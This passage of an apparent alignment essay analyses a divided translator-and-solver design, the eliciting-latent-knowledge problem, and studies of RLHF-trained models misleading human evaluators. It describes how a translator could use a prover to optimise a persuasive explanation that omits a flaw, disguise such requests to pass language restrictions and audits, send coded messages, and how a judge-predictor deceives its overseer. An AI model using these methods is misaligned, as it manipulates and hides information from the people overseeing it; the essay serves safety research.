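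Rank every design the solver might produce by how much the planner would like it, and let u be the share of designs that she would like less than a given one. For an ordinary design, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, high values are more likely, with density N·u^(N−1). The usual measure of how far selection has shifted the designs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average logarithm of that density over the chosen designs. Since the average of ln u for the best of N is −1/N, the result is:

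ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound in general. Ties, for instance, make the true figure smaller. The bound is about 1.8 nats for 16 designs and about 5.9 for 1,024, so the planner has to look at 64 times as many designs to raise the bound by about four nats.

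Selecting the best of N designs can't make any kind of design more than N times as likely as it was before. If one in a million of the solver's designs fools the planner badly, the best of 1,024 will do so at most about once in a thousand.

Reward inside training has no such built-in limit. If developers train the solver on the planner's approval, each round builds on the last, and the solver can move as far from its original behaviour as the reward pushes it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares best-of-N selection with training under a fixed limit on the divergence. If training moved a solver by 50 nats, a figure chosen only for illustration, the planner would have to choose from about 10^22 designs to shift them as far by selection alone. Developers can set a tighter limit or add a penalty for moving too far, but both depend on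 their code being correct. The sign error at OpenAI reversed a penalty of this kind.

The two methods also give the solver different amounts of information. A choice among 1,024 designs conveys at most ten bits, so 40 such choices add at most 400 bits to the 120,000 in the problems. The solver receives those bits only if somebody reports the choices back to it. A million yes-or-no ratings used in training could give the solver up to a million bits about what people approve of, which it would retain for every later problem. Developers who retrain a solver on the designs that planners picked lose the advantage of selection, because the planners' choices then act as a reward in training.

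### Security through obscurity

Christiano considered hiding information about people from an AI that answers questions, so that it could not predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. He expected some leakage, because things people made reveal how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He thought a moderate amount of leakage might be fine, but it would make him quite uncomfortable.

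Christiano's more general objection was that such a method depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He called this "security through obscurity", a term for defences that fail once the attacker learns how they work. Unlike a leaked secret key, facts about human psychology can't be replaced once a solver has worked them out. He preferred methods that would still be safe if the AI had a good model of people. He acknowledged that hiding information would avoid some of his own arguments that the problem is hard, and said he might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

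If the objection is right, more capable models should be better at recovering hidden facts, and some experiments suggest that they are. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can infer something that their training documents only hint at. In one task, a model worked out that an unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer further questions. This kind of inference was unreliable, particularly in smaller models. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used facts it had learned about invented chatbots to infer which of them had produced some sample text, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. Both papers tested models that are now old, and current ones may well do better.

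In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtered models improved at medical text as they grew, so in absolute terms filtering hid the subject slightly less well. But they improved more slowly than unfiltered models of the same size, so filtering became more effective by Rathi and Radford's measure, which compares the two. Rathi and Radford also warn that this trend may reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get past the filter or from a handful of examples in the prompt.

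None of these experiments involved a human-blind system. A model can recognise Paris from hints because it has already read about Paris, but a solver trained only on generated data would first have to develop the concept of a city. Christiano's objection is therefore stronger against a language model that has had some facts removed than against a solver that never had any. He also thought it applied especially to the AI he was discussing, which learns from people's answers to questions, something the solver in the divided design doesn't have to do.

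The upper limit resolves part of the objection, because no solver can extract information it never received. But today's solver probably uses only a small fraction of the information in its problems, and a better one may learn much more about the planner from the same 15 kilobytes.

Developers should therefore assume that the solver will eventually use everything it receives, and they should remove whatever it doesn't need. A small program between the translator and the solver could strip out names and comments, renumber the junctions at random and reject any problem above a fixed length. It could not remove the table of trips, because the solver needs it to work out where to send the buses.

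## Whether a language model and a formal prover together form one agent that models people

A program between the translator and the solver can strip names and comments out of a problem, but the translator still determines what the problem is about. The translator could therefore use a human-blind solver for work that depends on a detailed model of a person, and an engineer who inspected each component separately would miss this.

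The same difficulty arises with companies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit to suggest that tightly coordinated AI agents could form a group agent with beliefs and motives different from its members'. Likewise, a formal prover and a language model might together have a model of people even if the prover alone has none.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) introduced AlphaProof, a well-known pairing of a language model and a formal prover. The company published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. A fine-tuned version of the language model Gemini translated about a million mathematical problems from ordinary language into Lean, a formal language in which a small program can check proofs. A second network, the solver, searched for a proof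 or disproof of each statement and learned from every proof that passed the check. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the number of general training problems as 80 million.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into a formal language by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six, sometimes after generating variations of a problem and training on them for days. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

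The solver could not have read the million informal problems, and people had written very little formal mathematics for it to learn from. The formaliser could state problems formally but did not search for proofs. Together, they turned the human problems into practice for a strong prover. Translation errors probably did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem usually still has a proof or a disproof, but in the contest an error would have meant answering the wrong question.

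AlphaProof's solver had some information about people, since it began as a pre-trained language model and practised on problems that people had chosen to set. But Lean's checks determined which proofs it learned from, and two mathematicians marked its contest answers only at the end. Training therefore did not reward the combined system for predicting what would please people.

### A test for joint agency

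*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right will start going left if it learns that the cheese has been moved there. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it won't adapt to a wider pipe. The paper adds that an agent can emerge from several components that are not agents themselves.

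This definition suggests an experiment on the bus system. An engineer keeps the city, the budget and the request the same, but replaces a planner who skims the pages about the suburbs with one who skims the pages about the centre, and gives the system a chance to learn about the change. If only the explanation changes, the translator has adapted to its reader, which is part of its job. If the routes change too, so that the weak ones now run through the centre, a prediction about a person is guiding the solver's search, and the translator and solver are acting as one agent that models people.

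The experiment has to include the training process. By this definition, a finished network with fixed weights is usually not an agent, because it no longer adapts, but the network and its training process together can be one. An engineer who tests only the finished language model and prover could miss an adaptation that appears in the next version.

Repeating the training is expensive, so it helps to know which designs are likely to fail. Four features matter:

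- a shared objective, meaning one quantity that both components work to raise;
- repeated exchange, so that each new problem depends on earlier answers;
- shared memory, which keeps results from one call to the next;
- selection of the whole by human reaction, either through ratings in training or because the developer keeps whichever version customers prefer.

Two components form one agent when they share an objective and memory and exchange information. Selection based on people's reactions then gives that agent a reason to model them. The contents of the memory also matter. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes provers that carry reusable lemmas from one problem to the next. Storing lemmas is harmless here, but a record of the explanations that planners have accepted provides data for a model of people.

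Components can become integrated without sending each other messages. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1 guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. No copy saw the others' guesses, and the group learned only whether its total was too high or too low. When Riedl gave each copy a persona and told it to think about what the others might do, the copies took on stable, complementary roles directed at the target. One of his measures of integration is:

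S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

Here V is the group's error, X_k is the contribution of member k, t is the round, and I is mutual information. A positive S means the state of the whole predicts its own next state better than the members' separate predictions added together. Because the sum counts shared information more than once, S can be negative even in a closely integrated group.

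A planner's verdict could have the same effect as "too high" or "too low". So if the translator and solver both learn from it, they may not remain separate agents, even under a rule that they exchange only formal problems and designs.

### Four ways of joining the components

| Coupling | Shared objective | Repeated exchange | Shared memory | Selection by human reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | no | no | no | no |
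| Repeated queries | yes, for one task | yes | usually | not necessarily |
| Joint training on approval | yes | during training | in the weights | yes |
| Free choice of problem | yes, the translator's | not needed | not needed | if approval shaped the translator |

In a single pass, the translator writes one problem, the solver returns one design and the translator explains that design. If developers trained the translator for accurate translation and separately trained the solver for good scores, the pair has none of the four features. The translator can still mislead the planner, but the solver does not contribute to this.

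Repeated queries make the pair more useful. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), language models that translated mathematical statements into Lean produced acceptable versions 20–33% of the time in one attempt, and 58–65% when they could use search tools and read Lean's error messages. But those messages don't identify errors in meaning. The prompt included an instruction to check the meaning too, but the program didn't enforce it.

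AlphaProof Nexus, a later system built around AlphaProof, uses repeated exchange much more extensively. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes Gemini agents that write proof sketches with gaps and can call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps. All the agents share a store of AlphaProof's verdicts. Other Gemini agents rank the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the search ends when a sketch has no gaps left and passes validation. The system has a shared objective, exchange and memory, so it is reasonable to call it one agent. But its objective is a valid proof, and it does not select results by how people react to them.

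The same arrangement is riskier if the translator keeps asking the solver for designs until it gets one the planner will like. The limit on choosing the best of N designs doesn't apply if the translator rewrites the problem after each answer, because each new problem can move the solver closer to the designs the planner tends to approve.

Joint training on approval gives the pair all four features. Each rating of a finished network changes both components, so the solver also learns what planners like. This end-to-end training may also move goals into a component meant only to predict. For example, one part of the translator might predict what planners mean by "a long wait". If its developers train it separately and reward accuracy, it learns that most planners mean ten minutes. If they reward it whenever the planner approves the final network, it may learn to answer twenty, because a looser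 limit allows a cheaper network and planners approve cheap networks more often. The system then earns better ratings, but its developers understand it less well, because the part they still call a predictor now chooses whichever answer brings approval.

Engineers can look for this drift by asking planners what they meant and comparing the answers with the predictions. They can prevent it by training the predictor first and then freezing its weights. They could also freeze the solver's weights so that the ratings can't change it, but the translator could still learn which problems produce pleasing answers.

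### When the translator chooses the problem

A translator that is free to send the solver any problem can use it to write the explanation. Suppose the bus network is finished, and the translator has a hundred true sentences about it but room for only fourteen. It estimates, for each ordered pair of sentences, how much the planner's willingness to accept the design will rise if the second appears somewhere after the first. The result is a table with 9,900 entries. The translator then asks the solver to find a sequence of fourteen different items, s_1 to s_14, that maximises

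Σ w(s_i, s_j) over all i < j,

where w is the entry for a pair and each sequence contains 91 pairs. In ordinary language, the request is "find the explanation this reader is most likely to accept". The solver receives only numbers.

There are about 3.9 × 10^27 such paragraphs. A translator working alone might write a thousand and keep the best. By the measure used earlier for choosing among finished designs, choosing the best of 1,024 random paragraphs is a shift of at most 5.9 nats, while choosing the best of them all is a shift of about 63.5 nats. The solver might even supply a certificate that no other paragraph scores higher. Every sentence in the highest-scoring paragraph is true, but the paragraph omits the sentence about the district that lost its night bus, because including it would have lowered the score.

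The translator has a model of people but searches poorly. By choosing which problem to send to the solver, it can combine that model with the solver's strong search, even though the solver has no model of people. This can take a single call, without shared memory or joint training. If training rewards the translator for explanations that people accept and lets it call the solver, calls that combine the two abilities will raise its reward, even if no designer wants to deceive.

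Oversight of the solver doesn't help much here. Garrabrant hoped that an overseer could enforce a ban on all thinking about people, but an overseer inspecting this solver would find only arithmetic. The table still predicts what a person will approve, so it is a human model by the definition used from the start, and the solver holds it throughout the job. The information bound doesn't exclude the table either, because at ten bits per entry it is the same length as a table of trips for 100 junctions.

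A defender of the separation view can reply that the result is only as good as the table. If the translator estimates the planner's reactions badly, a strong search will tend to find a paragraph whose score is wrong, and the planner may find it odd rather than convincing. This limits what a weak translator can do at first, but the solver can also help improve the table. The translator can send it several thousand earlier explanations, coded as numbers, with a one or a zero for each verdict, and have it find the entries that best reproduce the verdicts. This is an ordinary statistical problem that requires good records from the translator more than skill.

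In the calculation with invented numbers, the split lost its advantage at the original incentive once the translator's ability reached about 0.49. By using the prover's search, the translator could reach that level even if it stayed weak on its own.

### Restricting the language and auditing the problems

The translator could get around an obvious defence, which is to restrict the language in which it can state problems. If the solver accepted only road maps, tables of trips and fleet sizes, the translator could disguise its request by calling the sentences junctions, calling the table entries trips per hour, and connecting every junction to every other by road. A one-way bus carries only passengers whose destination comes later on the route, so the solver's task would be to find the one-way line with fourteen stops that carries the most passengers. Trips can't be negative, but the translator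 can remove negative entries by adding the same number to every entry. This doesn't change which paragraph scores highest, because every paragraph has 91 pairs of sentences.

The disguise fails if the translator cannot supply the data. A fixed program could take the roads from a public map and the trips from the census, so that the translator sets only a few weights and limits. This is a good defence for bus networks, but it limits the solver to little else. The census has no ready table for a new kind of request, so somebody has to decide what the numbers stand for.

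There are also strong reasons to want a richer language. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out the plans of a British research programme to make formal verification far more widely useful. She argues that committing to any single existing modelling language would limit the applications too early, and the ones she lists include clinical trials, epidemiology and healthcare. A language that can describe how patients respond to a treatment can probably also describe how readers respond to a paragraph.

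Auditing leaves the language unrestricted and has people inspect each problem before the solver sees it. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to audit those. Mistakes can survive even in public collections of mathematical problems. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a theorem-proving system on Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research problems in Lean, and found several statements that did not express the intended conjecture. The formal statement of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, was missing a hypothesis, and the system produced a short disproof of the flawed version. Mathematicians had already proved the real conjecture, so the disproof exposed the mistake.

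This kind of check works only if a wrong problem gives a surprising answer. The problem about the fourteen sentences contains no mistake, since it states exactly what the translator wants, and its answer is an unremarkable list of numbers. An auditor would have to ask where all 9,900 entries came from. She could require a source outside the translator for each entry, but then the translator could pose only problems that have such sources.

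The number of problems also makes auditing difficult. Adamczewski used 492 conjectures that a Gemini-based agent had translated into Lean, did not check the translations again, and thought it likely that some were wrong. A few errors did not matter much for his purpose, which was to compare language models. Human auditors could not keep up with a translator that sends thousands of problems a day, and the natural remedy is to have another language model read them. Jiang and colleagues describe Palomar, a registry of formal results that already works partly in this way. One program checks that a proof establishes the formal claim, and a separate model-assisted check compares the claim with its description in ordinary language. However, an auditing model might miss the same errors as the translator, or collude with it.

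### General models with a proof checker

AlphaProof had a specialised prover, but by the autumn of 2026 many leading systems for formal mathematics are general language models that call a proof checker. In *h1*, Moalla and colleagues put such models in a simple loop. The model edits a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again, and it periodically summarises what it has learned. One successful attempt included 1,123 of these summaries. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of 672 university competition problems in the loop. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model with public weights, matched AlphaProof's score of 50 on 100 research problems with known solutions, with an estimated spending limit of less than 30 cents per problem.

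Adamczewski compared general models with AlphaProof Nexus on his 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Claude Opus 4.8, with a few basic tools, resolved 30% of them, while Nexus had resolved 9% at a similar cost per solution. Nexus relied on a slightly older language model, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But Moalla and colleagues compared their loop with the full Nexus system on five open problems, using the same language model in both, and the loop gave better results for the money.

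Specialised components are still in use. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that combines a fine-tuned proof-search model with a pipeline for informal reasoning. Some kind of checking loop also seems to matter. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro on its own gave a wrong proof of a statement in algebra, while GPT-5.5 found a correct one in 44 minutes inside Rethlas, a program that alternates between generating and verifying.

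In a system like *h1*, the component that searches was also trained on an enormous amount of text about people, and the human-blind component is the proof checker, which doesn't search. OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, announced in September 2026, is an extreme case. According to Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and exchanged about 2.7 million messages, and that formalising and checking the result in Lean took another 17 hours.

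These systems keep the benefit of certificates. Adamczewski assumed that the models might cheat, so he let each one work in a sealed environment, compiled its proof in a second environment and checked it in a third against his own copy of the statement. But the separation view requires a human-blind solver as well as independent checking. In mathematics, a developer who insists on a human-blind solver now has to train a special one and may well get worse results, a loss that Shah thought few developers would accept. In other fields the disadvantage may be smaller. For example, the bus-routing program in *AlphaTransit* did not need a language model.

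For a weaker separation, a developer could use two copies of the same general model, one as translator and one as solver, and give the solver only formal problems. The solver would then lack facts about this particular planner but might still have enough information about planners in general to use a few hints in a problem.

Neither Adamczewski nor Moalla and colleagues measured manipulation, so their comparisons bear only on how much separation reduces mathematical performance, not on how much it improves safety. To measure the safety gain, researchers could build a single system and a split one from the same language model, give both the same requests, and plant a serious flaw in some of the designs. They would reward both systems for explanations that readers accept and count how often readers accept a flawed design. A second split system, whose translator could send the solver any problem,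 would show how much of the gain depends on controlling which problems the translator sends.

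## The honest translator and the one that predicts its judge

Researchers who plant a flaw in a bus network can tell whether an explanation hides it, because they know where it is. A planner using the system for real work doesn't know what flaws to look for. If only the solver has found a flaw, she needs the translator to report it, and she can't reward a translator for reporting something she never learns about.

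*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, named this problem. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out to do its job but does not show in its output. Eliciting it means training a model to report it honestly.

### The diamond and the camera

The example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate. A model, called the forecaster here, takes the camera's recent pictures and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences keep a thief out, while others let him take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still on its pedestal. The two kinds of video look the same,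 but to predict the second, the forecaster must have represented the screen somewhere in its calculations.

The owner therefore trains a second model, the translator, to read the forecaster's internal state and answer questions in ordinary language. The forecaster is the solver in this example. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the translator could follow either of two policies. A faithful translator finds the diamond's position in the forecaster's state and answers no. A judge-predictor works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and answers yes.

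The obvious training method uses scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, and any tampering is plain to see. Both policies answer every question about these scenes correctly, so training on them doesn't select for either one. The policies differ only in scenes where a person would be fooled, and people can't label those correctly.

In the transit example, an incomplete statistic can mislead the planner as the fake screen would. Suppose a design withdraws the night bus from a distant district, and the average wait falls because the Bloomington score leaves out people whom no bus serves. The planner looks at the chart and asks whether the night service has improved everywhere. A faithful translator tells her which district has lost its bus, while a judge-predictor predicts that the chart will satisfy her and says yes. Practice on villages with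 two bus routes would not have revealed the difference, because there she could follow every bus herself.

### A hundred wrong labels

Mistakes in the labels make matters worse. Suppose people label 10,000 yes-or-no questions and get 100 of them wrong. A faithful translator that answers every question correctly will be marked wrong 100 times, while a translator that perfectly predicts the labels will repeat the labellers' mistakes and never be marked wrong. If training simply minimises marked errors, it will select the translator that predicts the labels.

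This assumes the mistakes are predictable. If the labellers had pressed the wrong key at random, no policy could predict which 100 labels were wrong, and both would lose the same marks. But people misjudge a vault or a bus network mostly because of things like a misleading picture or a habit of skimming, which a good model of people captures.

Whether 100 errors decide the outcome depends on how strongly training favours simple policies. One way to weigh errors against simplicity is to count the bits needed to write down a policy together with a list of the labels it gets wrong. The number of ways to choose 100 questions out of 10,000 is the binomial coefficient C(10,000, 100), so the faithful translator's list takes

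log₂ C(10,000, 100) ≈ 803 bits.

By this measure, training selects the faithful translator only if its description is more than 803 bits shorter than the judge-predictor's. That is about a hundred bytes, far less than any full description of how people judge. If the judge-predictor had to build a human model from nothing, and faithful translation were simple, the wrong labels would hardly matter. Neural networks don't minimise this sum exactly, so the figure is only a guide.

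Christiano and colleagues also treated wrong labels as the lesser problem. They expected that a method that favours honesty when the labels are perfect would tolerate a few mistakes. They reasoned that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest model, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is safe. To reach that rate, they suggested having an AI critic point out how a label might be wrong, and rechecking the few examples that influence the result most.

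They also suggested penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. This helps with wording too, because any fact can be stated in many ways. A comment under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that predicting the words a person would choose takes a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. A loss that penalises any wording other than the labeller's therefore rewards modelling the labeller, even when every label is true.

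### Two routes to the judge's answers

A translator that models people already has most of what it needs to predict its judge. To formalise a request, it has to predict what the planner means by "a long wait", and it can use the same machinery to predict what she will conclude from a chart. Training then only has to make it base its answers on that prediction, which might take far fewer bits than learning to interpret the solver. Christiano described this danger in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*.

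He described another route to the same failure in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, one that needs no existing human model. The AI and the person describe the world in different concepts. The forecaster might keep track of what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks of a diamond that is either in the vault or in a thief's bag. Christiano wrote the two policies as

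HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Here q is the question and ω is the observation, such as a video. s describes a course of events in the person's concepts, and s′ describes it in the AI's. P and P′ give the probabilities of those events, and O and O′ give what a camera would record. The first policy works out which events, in the person's concepts, would explain the video. The second works out what happened in the AI's concepts and converts the result with c, the correspondence between the two sets of concepts.

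The honest policy has to contain c, which may be very long if the AI's concepts are strange. The other policy needs only P and O, the person's own picture of the world. The AI can learn that picture in training even if it starts without one, because thousands of answers to questions about videos show how people reason from what they see. Christiano said this argument didn't feel very solid, and that c might turn out to be simple.

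Hiding information about people would deal with the first danger, reuse of a human model, because the AI would have no such model. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano doubted that it would deal with the second, that the AI learns to simulate people on its own, because the training answers reveal people's concepts. But he conceded that hiding information breaks some of his own arguments. That concession applies to both dangers, so learning to simulate people may be harder than he feared. His objection about security through obscurity also applies to both. Christiano and colleagues later focused on models that learn to simulate people on their own, because methods that only prevent reuse would not rule this out.

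In the divided design, the translator is the component that learns to answer questions, so the first route is open however well the solver is isolated. A solver trained without human text may also develop concepts further from the planner's, which would make c longer. Separation could then make honest answers harder to learn than in a single system, unless the solver passes its results to the translator in terms people have defined.

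### Remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues tested remedies in a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which it fails. They rejected a method if the breaker found even one coherent failure, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail in practice.

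One way to improve the labels is to have someone who knows more supply them. A person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person, and then labels the scene truthfully. If the camera has a hundred known weaknesses and the operator exploits the ninth, an observer who thinks of only three others will miss it, and a model that copies the observer will answer wrongly. But training could instead produce a model that reasons as well as any person and checks all hundred weaknesses. That model fails only when the trick depends on something no person understands, and the operator can't stage such a trick.

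AI assistants could extend what people understand, giving the operator better tricks to stage. The breaker replies that the forecaster gained its knowledge through gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network to fit data, and that this may take much less computation than producing explanations people can follow. With the same amount of computation, the forecaster's knowledge could then still exceed that of the people who label its scenes.

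Both policies fit the labels, so other remedies are meant to favour the honest one on different grounds. One is a penalty on complexity, but it favours the judge-predictor when the forecaster is large enough. The judge-predictor needs an entire human model, but the size of that model is fixed. The faithful translator only needs to locate a few concepts in the forecaster, but the mapping it uses to do so can grow with the forecaster.

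A penalty on computing time can fail in a subtler way. It is meant to favour the faithful translator, which should be able to answer earlier because the forecaster works out that the diamond is gone before it works out the final picture. But suppose the thief disables the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is disabled, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it isn't yet settled whether the thief will take it. A model under pressure to answer quickly can say "safe" at that point by predicting the owner's belief.

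Comparing answers across many scenes can also expose a judge-predictor. In one of the report's examples, a harmless-looking pattern of memory use helps to break the camera. When the pattern occurs, the forecaster gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really protects the diamond. A person who doesn't know what the pattern does considers the two equally likely. The picture looks safe about half the time, so the judge-predictor reports each explanation in about 25% of cases. It hardly ever reports both, though independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. People could penalise this odd correlation, but a more elaborate judge-predictor could predict the check and adjust its answers. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample was far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

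Christiano's own remedy, in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, would offset the complexity of honest translation. Training would first fix how the model answers questions honestly, then use those answers to narrow down which human models are possible. Specifying the human model would then take fewer bits, which would make up for the bits used to specify honesty. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of later work with Christiano, identified numerous problems with the method and patched some of them. Christiano did not think the method would work as it stood for people and AIs with mismatched concepts.

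In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center asked the public for ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, totalling $274,000. A popular suggestion was to reward the translator when its answers help another AI with a task, since true answers should be more useful than a person's guesses. But the translator could pass information to the other AI in a code, for example through its choice of words. Limiting it to yes or no would not fully solve this, because it could still send coded information through its answers to questions that people can't check.

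Another proposal was to penalise a translator whose answers jump when the forecaster's internal state has barely changed, because the truth often changes gradually while appearances change suddenly. For example, a thief might raise the fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. A faithful translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, while a judge-predictor switches from "stolen" to "safe". The center's counterexample was a forecaster that stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest translator's answers would jump too.

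No method in the 2021 report survived every counterexample, but as a practical precaution the report recommends training many translators by different methods and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A planner could likewise use five translators and investigate every district that any of them flags. She would need at least one translator that detects the problem, and she could not reward any of them for raising alarms. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

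### A theorem and some tests

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this argument into a theorem. It represents training as a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which quantities affect which others, what the AI can observe and what its reward depends on. In the paper's example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind and answers questions about the weather. Its developers see the same measurements but have no record of the sunshine. They can reward its answers about temperature, but they can't make the reward depend directly on the actual sunshine.

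According to the theorem, no training method whose feedback depends only on what the AI does is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. The method may instead produce an AI that simulates how people evaluate its answers. But Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, correct feedback can give an AI an incentive to answer honestly.

The theorem rules out certainty but does not establish how often training would go wrong. It also leaves room for methods that examine how a model computes its answers, such as the penalties on complexity and computing time. According to Friedl and colleagues, the theorem applies to systems that are not agents, such as Scientist AI, a design proposed by Bengio and colleagues. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by building a translator that answers questions and pursues no goals of its own.

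Experiments give some reason to hope that honesty generalises. In tests described in 2025 on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic trained some models to lie about a secret rule or a hidden goal, and another to solve mathematical problems correctly only when the prompt contained a password. The most effective methods for making these models honest were variants of fine-tuning on general honesty, using examples unrelated to the secrets. A translator would need that kind of generalisation. However, the researchers had planted the secrets and could check the answers, so the tests don't show whether a model would report a fact that its trainers couldn't discover. A model trained to lie may also differ from one that has merely learned to say what people expect.

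### Knowledge stated in a formal language

The vault is difficult because the forecaster's knowledge lies in the internal state of a neural network, which nobody designed to be readable. The bus solver, by contrast, returns lists of departure times and junctions, with the junctions numbered as on a public road map. A short program can work out from these lists whether a district still has a night bus. For questions like this, the planner doesn't need to elicit anything from the solver. She can also train the translator on the program's answers instead of her own judgements. The judge-predictor then loses marks wherever she would have been wrong, while the faithful translator doesn't.

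This works because people defined the terms, and an exact language alone would not be enough. Christiano and colleagues show why with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few fixed rules. Their forecaster represents the state of every cell exactly. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, which are really patterns of cells. As the objects get larger, the translator needs longer patterns to recognise them, while the rules people use to reason about objects grow more slowly. Beyond some size, predicting what people will believe is simpler than recognising the objects, even though the forecaster's description is completely explicit.

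A solver could create the same difficulty by inventing its own vocabulary. If it grouped Bloomington's junctions by some quantity that helps its search but matches nothing on the map, the translator would have to learn what the quantity means. Developers can reduce this problem by requiring the final design and its certificate to use only terms from the map, the timetable and the census.

Even then, the solver may have produced information that it was never asked to return. It might have tried thousands of networks that all failed when one bridge was closed. If the specification doesn't mention bridges, the certificate won't either. The planner could ask for a new formal problem in which the bridge is closed, but only if she thinks of the bridge. An honest report of what the solver had found would tell her about it, but the original problem was how to get such a report from an opaque solver.

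The translator's own knowledge is harder to put into a formal language. The translator turned the planner's hospital request into a problem about average journeys, and its human model may contain enough to show that she would reject this reading if she understood it. When she asks whether this is the problem she meant, the same human model can also predict which answer will satisfy her. A program can check the night buses against the timetable, but it has nothing to check this answer against. The planner has to label the answer as right or wrong herself, and she may not be able to read the formal problem.

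## What happened when language models were trained on approval

A developer who trains the translator on the planner's labels rewards it for whatever the planner accepts. This is approval training, which rewards a model when people like its output, or when a second model trained on their ratings predicts that they will. The most common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most chatbots go through something like it. Researchers have tested whether this kind of training makes models more likely to mislead people, and OpenAI saw a related effect in a product it had already released.

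### Wrong answers that people accepted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People with access to the story then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it.

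After training, people accepted a much larger share of the models' wrong answers. The share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward came from a model of human judgements on this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it came from a model of general chatbot preferences. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models' accuracy barely improved. Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the evaluators earned more for correct judgements and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before.

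The models trained on approval invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed. A model that Wen and colleagues trained on whether its answers were correct misled people far less often when it was wrong.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly on the story task. The reward model scored each answer without access to the story, and the training program cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. They fixed both faults for the general reward model, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then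 rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been truncated in training.

The critics accept that approval training creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the study shows how strong that incentive is in an ordinary training run. Their repair supports this doubt, at least for the story task.

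One of the two faults is realistic for a translator, however, because a planner who can't read the formal problem is much like a reward model that hasn't seen the story. She can reward an explanation only for sounding right. The other fault is less realistic because the translator can read the problem it wrote and the design the solver returned, so it has the information it needs to be accurate if somebody can reward accuracy.

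### Targeting gullible users

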